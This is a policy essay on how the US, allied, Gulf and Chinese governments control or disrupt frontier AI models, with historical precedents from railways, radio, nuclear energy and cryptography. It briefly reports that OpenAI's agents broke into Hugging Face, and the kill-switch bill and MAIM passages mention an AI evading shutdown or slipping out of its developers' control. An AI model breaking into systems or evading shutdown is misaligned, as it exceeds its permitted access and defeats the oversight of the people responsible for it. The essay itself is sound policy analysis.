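There was some reason to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic. Hegseth, who was still fighting the company in court, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on comparable models. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, however, suggest that officials were worried about powerful models more generally. Even so, OpenAI got to negotiate before releasing its model, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using.

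Developers now have good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the executive order's process. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that the White House said it had finished its framework for covered frontier models on schedule, but didn't disclose what the framework contains or who would review the models.

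### Proposals for a legal power to block models

Days before the June order, Anthropic had asked for a law allowing governments to block dangerous models. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that decisions to block a model should rely on assessments by independent experts, with protections against political favouritism. The company repeated the request in its June 12 statement, saying the process should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

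Congress has since received several proposals but passed none. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the secretary could issue a provisional order before completing an investigation, but would have to give reasons and say how the developer could get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

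Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security and require large developers to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review before release.

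On October 16, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's own draft AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
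|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting others | Federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What could justify stopping a model | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Incidents such as an AI evading shutdown, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
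| Main limits or penalties | Provisional orders last 45 days and final ones 90, unless renewed | Fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Court gives no deference to Commerce or outside evaluators |

Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. It would require independent evaluations, but the evaluators could certify themselves,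 and LawAI's Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after June. But protecting a company from arbitrary orders doesn't require such a one-sided test, and the FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits would address many of the same complaints. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

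These proposals would probably have led to different outcomes in June. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk counts a model's help with cyber weapons only if the help isn't otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, Amazon's report wouldn't have been enough for a final order. Lutnick might still have taken Fable 5 offline for up to 45 days with a provisional order, but he would have had to tell Anthropic why. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have stayed online until he convinced a judge.

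Officials might also be able to get around the FRONTIER Act's protections. The Act would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could instead say that a model might help Chinese military intelligence, argue that the Act's limits didn't apply, and send another is-informed letter.

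## Datacenters abroad, and how other states exert control

Two governments can exert control over an American company's model running in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. The host country can send police into the building, seize the machines or cut the power. The United States can order the company to switch off the model, withhold its encryption keys or stop supplying new versions.

Either the German or the US government could stop Claude from running in a Frankfurt datacenter, but neither could easily keep it running if the other objected. If Germany seized the datacenter, the readable weights would disappear from the chips' memory when the machines lost power, and if Anthropic had encrypted the stored copy, it could withhold the key. Germany would still have the chips, which could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Claude from the datacenter,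 but it couldn't send marshals to seize the machines.

### The planned campus in Abu Dhabi

Two governments can agree in advance on who will control a site. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with about five times the capacity of SpaceX's two COLOSSUS sites. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the datacenters. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised to tighten identity checks on customers.

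The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that the first datacenter would meet "robust US security standards", but doesn't list them. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American datacenters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of the president, controls the landlord, G42.

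A US regulation of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies and eight named American companies receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The eight include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can also receive them, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. If they became US companies, the United States would be the home state of the campus's builder and could command it directly.

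The approvals also don't override export rules about who will use an item and for what. Those rules include the provision on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited against Anthropic in June, so Commerce could still cut off an approved company with a letter.

This power is strongest before the chips arrive. Once a few hundred thousand chips are in Abu Dhabi, the United States can refuse to send replacements and order the American operators to leave, but the UAE controls the building, the electricity and the police. If the UAE government seized the site, it would probably get several useful years out of the hardware but lose access to the next generation. For a country trying to become a centre of AI, that loss would outweigh the gain, so the UAE's own interests may protect the site better than any security clause.

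Critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE is the only country in the new, more trusted US export category that doesn't belong to the international export control groups. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the technology might reach China, and that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump crypto company. The Commerce Department argues that the UAE has been a close partner against Iran, and that a US export control officer works there to watch for diversion.

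### The CLOUD Act

The home state can also demand data. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it.

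The Act applies to data a company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If an American cloud company can retrieve a customer's saved prompts from a datacenter in Frankfurt, a US court can order it to hand them over. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid order, and the Act doesn't make a company decrypt data that it has no key for. Because the Act covers only disclosure, a prosecutor might use it to get a copy of stolen weights as evidence, but an agency couldn't use it to acquire a model for its own work or to shut one down.

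Obeying one government can mean breaking another's law. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court order isn't by itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad, unless an international agreement supports it. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

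### Sovereign clouds and data embassies

Cloud companies have responded by offering services that promise more local control, which they loosely market as "sovereign cloud". AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Separate German companies run it, EU residents staff it, and AWS designed it to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of Amazon. But Amazon still owns it. If the US government ordered Amazon to close an account there, the German managers might refuse, arguing that German law forbade them to comply. Nobody knows who would win, because no such case has reached a court.

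France prefers to put the operator under French ownership. Orange and Capgemini, two French companies, own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud software from French datacenters. The French defence company Thales controls a similar venture that uses Google's software. A US court would find it much harder to command these operators, but they need a steady supply of American software updates and chips.

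A data embassy instead limits what the territorial state can do. Estonia, which worries about a Russian invasion, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records there. Estonia owns the servers, and Luxembourg promised that its officials wouldn't enter the premises or seize the servers without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would offer similar protection to foreign governments and companies using its datacenters.

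| Arrangement | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's ordinary datacenter in Europe | The data stay in Europe unless someone orders or arranges a transfer | The US can order the company to disclose data or stop service |
| A sovereign cloud that an American company owns | Local managers can resist an order and keep the machines running | The American parent still owns the service |
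| A local company running American software | The US has no direct authority over the operator | The operator needs American updates and chips |
| A data embassy | The territorial state gives up its right to enter | The supplier's home state can still command the supplier, and the host can break its promise |

For an AI model, the most important question is whether the developer hands over a working copy of the weights. If an American developer gave a copy to a French operator under the terms that Anthropic accepted for Claude on military networks, the developer couldn't switch it off, even if the US government ordered it to. A sovereign cloud that only forwards requests to a model running in the United States doesn't give this protection. Developers have good reason to be reluctant to hand over copies, since somebody could steal each one, and the US government could require a licence to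 send the weights abroad.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide Khan with services, wherever their servers were.

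The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection" from its services.

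Both accounts could be accurate, since one official can lose an account while the organisation keeps its contract. Neither establishes whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court did so to protect everyone else's service, and Microsoft declined to explain the process. The answer matters for judging Microsoft, but less for a foreign government assessing its own risk. In both cases, the prosecutor of a European institution lost his email because of an American sanctions order, and using European servers would not have prevented it.

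Microsoft had already promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend their cloud services, but this didn't reassure the ICC. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

### What other states lost in June 2026

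When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign governments and companies had no warning and usually no claim under their contracts. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a second cloud supplier didn't help, because customers lost the models at the same time whichever cloud company they used. They call countries that rely on models from the United States or China "dependent states."

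Cooperation with American safety testing didn't protect an ally either. Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, but British users lost access to it along with everyone else. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 on June 26, the organisations he approved were American. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

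The immediate harm was limited, because the outage lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models kept working. CEPA's larger complaint is that Washington showed it could use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy. Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether what happened in June was an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a tool once they have seen it work.

They don't think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. They expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. National datacenters don't remove the dependence, since about 70% of the national AI projects in an index they cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Their more affordable options are:

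| Option | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines running open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive information |
| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by large developers |
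| Staff who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

The first estimate looks realistic for a government's own needs, given what it costs to rent chips for Kimi K3. Serving millions of citizens would cost far more, so a small country could more easily provide AI to its ministries and hospitals than to its whole economy.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. They want governments to store the weights themselves, because the United States might also restrict the distribution of Chinese open models, and to practise switching over. The open model would still need enough chips to run and would be weaker at some jobs, such as finding security flaws.

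The United Kingdom's case shows the limits of spending. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power and has one of the leading institutes for testing AI, but its main AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mostly diplomatic. They suggest that allies negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions. The president who signed such a promise could still break it, but doing so would at least be politically damaging.

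### Iran's attacks on Gulf datacenters

A hostile state can stop a model without any authority over the company or the territory. On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS datacenters in the UAE. A third drone landed near an AWS datacenter in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware reports in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the research firm Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

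AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that if one fails, the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, a distance that protects against a fire or a local power cut but not a drone campaign. About 60 AWS services failed or slowed down, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and the disruption spread to banks, payment systems and delivery apps. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. In September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS still listed its services in the area as disrupted.

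Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence functions. AWS wouldn't comment on Iran's claim, and it isn't known whether the strikes affected any military work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians, which is especially difficult when a datacenter serves both an army and a country's banks.

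The host governments may not have known what was running in these datacenters. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, asserts that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data, and that the US government hadn't meaningfully consulted Gulf governments. If so, the host governments bore a risk they hadn't agreed to, even though they had the legal power to inspect the datacenters.

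Iran then widened its threats, publishing a list of 29 technology sites in four countries. On April 3 it released a video of the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, Stargate UAE. An officer threatened to destroy the site if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web (2026). The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE is now rethinking the campus. Four said it would probably become a network of datacenters across the country, and that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) argues that the strikes did not show that the region's investment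 in AI was a mistake. Moving the work elsewhere would reduce the danger from Iran but not from an enemy with longer-range weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the vulnerability of datacenters could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

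If the United States seemed close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, China would have two reasons to stop it. Success might give the United States permanent military dominance, and if the developers lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. China could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the datacenter's power supply and cooling, and eventually bomb the datacenter. Because the United States could do the same to China, neither would gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this already roughly describes the situation. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large datacenters far from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

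Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on attacking first to prevent something that might not happen. Bombing a datacenter in Texas could start a war, which the threat was supposed to avoid.

It is also hard to decide when to act, because AI progress is gradual and happens inside computers, where it is less obvious than a missile launch. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubts that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or be confident that sabotage would do more than delay it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that states would have to set the threshold for acting well before the dangerous stage, because the last steps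 might come too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work without perfect information, because a state that isn't sure what its rival will tolerate has reason to be careful.

The Gulf attacks support one part of the proposal, because they show that a state will strike commercial datacenters and can put them out of service for months. They are weaker evidence for the rest, because Iran was already at war, the buildings it hit were in countries much weaker than the United States, and customers could move their work elsewhere. Training a frontier model is harder to move because it needs a very large connected cluster, but a finished model can survive as a copy on a drive. The UAE's response also weakens the case for MAIM, because if governments spread out their datacenters and put them inside mountains, sabotage becomes harder and the threat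 less credible.

### How China directs private AI companies

China's government doesn't own Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it has many ways to direct them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize AI companies because it can already get most of what it wants from them.

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a model with China's internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. The testing standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The state can shape a model's trained behaviour this way without accessing the weights. The requirement doesn't cover models a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Foreigners who download an open-weight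 model can also retrain it to answer the forbidden questions.

The Communist Party also works inside companies. Chinese law requires a company to let party members among its staff form a branch, though the influence of these branches varies widely. In some important companies, the state holds a "golden share", a small stake with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

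Computing power gives Chinese officials another way to reward cooperation. Local governments issue vouchers that help AI companies rent chips, and state-owned companies are building large datacenters. The Cairo Review reports that China's latest five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services and a national system for directing work to available machines. Officials have also pushed companies towards Chinese chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

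The state has sometimes restricted people's travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly from fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

Moving a company abroad doesn't necessarily end this control. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal. China was no longer the territorial state and arguably not the home state, but it had authority over people who had come back to visit.

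Outsiders disagree about how closely Chinese developers work with the military. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the developers are deeply involved. A US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would tighten its control if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a war over Taiwan seemed near. Even then, it predicts that officials would start with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets chips. With these measures, the state could make a private company work like a national laboratory without owning it.

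The main argument against going that far is that it would make the models worse. Chinese developers depend on talented young engineers, foreign users and the freedom to try unusual designs. If researchers had to spend their time reporting to officials, the best might leave, and their company could fall behind no matter how many chips the state gave it.

DeepSeek may have experienced a mild version of this. According to the Financial Times in August 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but it couldn't complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers in its offices. It went back to training on Nvidia's chips, and the model was late. A government worried about American export controls might still think the delay worthwhile if it helped Huawei improve. China's existing controls didn't stop Moonshot from getting within about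 three months of the best public American models, so a serious loss of performance would probably require much heavier control than Beijing has used so far.

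## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Some writers expect the US government to take charge of AI because they think states always take charge of technologies that change the balance of power. Grogan (2026) argues this in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writing that dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) such as nuclear energy, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography all came under government authority by different paths, and that AI is following them.

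Grogan limits the claim to "national security applications". In the narrow sense, this means only that an army controls the technology its own soldiers use, which is unsurprising. The claim matters much more to a company like Anthropic if it means that the state can eventually command a technology's private owners or decide who else may use it. History supports this broader claim for nuclear energy, but much less well for radio, cryptography and satellites.

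### Railways and telephones in the First World War

Private companies owned nearly all American railways when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By that winter, loaded freight cars were stuck outside the eastern ports and coal was running short. A 1916 law let the president take over transport systems in wartime, and President Wilson used it in December 1917. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railways as one national system.

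The railways' shareholders kept ownership. In March 1918, Congress promised them rent based on the railways' average operating income over the three years ending in June 1917. The government lost more than $1 billion on the railways before returning them on March 1, 1920. Congress strengthened federal regulation of the industry at the same time.

The government next took over the telephone and telegraph companies. In July 1918, the House of Representatives voted 222–4 to let the president take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems during the war, with just compensation for the owners (Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 178*). Wilson's proclamation, in the Congressional Record, covered "each and every telegraph and telephone system" under US jurisdiction and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge.

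According to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*, Burleson had long hoped to bring the telephones into the Post Office, as European countries had done, so the war wasn't his only reason for wanting them. After the takeover, the companies' managers and employees stayed in their jobs. Burleson raised rates and added charges for installing and moving telephones, and the public turned against the takeover. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1919, but the government returned the lines to the companies on August 1 of that year.

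These takeovers show that the US government can quickly take control of a large private industry if Congress has passed a law allowing it. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills. Government control can also be brief, lasting just over two years for the railways and one year for the telephones.

### How the Navy kept a radio transmitter out of British hands

Wilson left radio out of his 1918 proclamation because the Navy already controlled it, according to *Wilson to Take Charge of Wires*, a newspaper report from that July. The Navy had taken over private radio stations when the United States entered the war. Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted to keep them permanently, but he couldn't persuade Congress, and the owners got them back on March 1, 1920.

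By then, the Navy had found another way to influence the industry. The American company General Electric (GE) made the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter powerful enough to send reliable signals across an ocean. In early 1919, British Marconi sought exclusive use of it, offering about $3 million for 24 transmitters and later another $1 million towards development costs. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and US naval officers feared that the sale would let it dominate long-distance radio too.

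Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes how the Navy stopped the sale. Howeth was a retired naval captain and tells the story largely from the Navy's side. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then the acting Navy secretary, asked GE to talk to the department before making a final agreement. On April 7 and 8, Rear Admiral William Bullard and another officer, Stanford Hooper, met GE's directors in New York. Bullard appealed to their patriotism and told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. Hooper later wrote in *Radio Broadcast* that Young came to see the British deal as "unpatriotic". The directors voted to end the negotiations.

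The Navy did all this without giving GE a legal order. President Wilson's part is uncertain. Howeth found no record of the instructions Daniels gave Bullard, and nobody examined the president's role until 1929, after he and Bullard had died.

GE had spent more than $1 million on a machine with no obvious buyer. Young and the officers agreed that GE should start its own international radio service, and the Navy helped draft a charter promising to ask Congress for a monopoly. Daniels wouldn't sign it without consulting Congress and his cabinet colleagues, so GE went ahead without one. In September, GE bought British Marconi's 364,826 shares in its American subsidiary. The British directors were reluctant to sell, but believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations on US territory.

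The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17, 1919, and soon took over the Marconi subsidiary's stations and patents. Its founding rules required every director and officer to be a US citizen and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. RCA's board also invited President Wilson to choose a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. He approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings.

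The Navy had secured American ownership, but it soon found that RCA wouldn't always cooperate. In 1920, at the Navy's urging, GE and the telephone company AT&T agreed to share their radio patents so that the public could buy better vacuum tubes. RCA then refused to sell tubes to rival communications companies, or to shipowners who didn't use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly, and that the company's staff had begun telling the Navy what equipment it could have. The Navy was the largest single American user of radio, as Howeth notes, but it still had to write letters asking for better treatment.

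The Justice Department brought antitrust charges in 1930 against RCA, which the government had helped to create. RCA then separated from GE and Westinghouse, another electrical company that had joined the group (Cooper Hewitt).

RCA is probably the closest of these precedents to the informal pressure on AI companies in 2026. The Navy got what it most wanted because GE's directors were sympathetic, the British feared new legislation, and GE hoped for government help. But once RCA owned the patents and stations, the Navy had less to offer the company or threaten it with.

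### Nuclear energy

The US government itself paid for the nuclear industry, so it never had to take the industry from private owners. During the Second World War, companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran nuclear plants as government contractors.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 seemed to make this arrangement permanent. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for making fissile material. It also restricted information about weapons and fissile material from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

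By the early 1950s, Britain and the Soviet Union were developing nuclear power, and American companies wanted to do the same. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government kept title to the fuel. For ten years, power companies could only lease the enriched uranium inside their reactors, much as a datacenter operator can own machines that run someone else's model.

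Private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a serious nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the available insurance. In 1964, Congress also allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel and required power companies to own theirs by mid-1973. The government ran the uranium enrichment plants until the 1990s.

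Nuclear energy supports Grogan's claim better than the other cases do. The government gave up ownership in stages but kept its authority. A company still can't run a power reactor without a federal licence, and no private company may own a nuclear weapon. The government didn't need to own the civilian industry to control it, because inspectors could find the reactors and officials could refuse to license them.

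The government was much less successful at controlling nuclear knowledge. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had worked on the American project. In March 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Anyone who read the letter or the article still needed fissile material and a great deal of engineering to build a bomb.

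### Cryptography from the 1970s to 2000

For most of the twentieth century, governments did most of the serious work on codes. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, lost its near-monopoly in the 1970s. Banks needed to protect electronic payments, and university researchers published new methods that let strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key.

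The NSA first tried to influence the design of commercial codes. When IBM was developing the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 1977, the agency persuaded the company that a shorter key would be enough. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The standard's key was 56 bits long. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a code that only it could afford to break.

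Researchers came under pressure too. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional engineering society warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography might violate arms export laws. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The following year, the government placed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Both orders attracted bad publicity, and officials withdrew them within months.

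As a compromise, a committee of academics and NSA representatives recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA rarely asked for changes, but it could not make anyone delay publication.

Export rules had more effect. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allowed about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations.

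The rules were also hard to enforce. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half. Police with legal permission for a wiretap could get both halves and listen to the call. Private buyers didn't have to use Clipper, though Grogan describes such schemes as "mandatory key escrow demands". The government persuaded AT&T to put the chip in a secure telephone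 and bought thousands, but hardly anyone else wanted one. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access while still using the encryption. The plan had effectively failed by 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in 1995. Officials had told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, because the rules classed it as a munition. In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restricted its publication. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

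By then the government also had commercial reasons to relax its export controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of almost any strength to most countries after a technical review.

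The state still has some power over cryptography. The NSA decides which codes protect classified networks, and exporters need permission for some sales. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 also described the agency's covert efforts to weaken commercial encryption. But the government failed to keep strong encryption away from ordinary people and foreign states, despite trying for more than two decades.

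### The NSA's reported request to AI companies

In 2026, the NSA again faced private researchers whose work could affect national security, this time because they were using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. The results were public at first. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed digital signature scheme and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result endangered systems in use.

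Later discoveries were more sensitive. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

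On December 2, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which rely on encryption, fell sharply that week.

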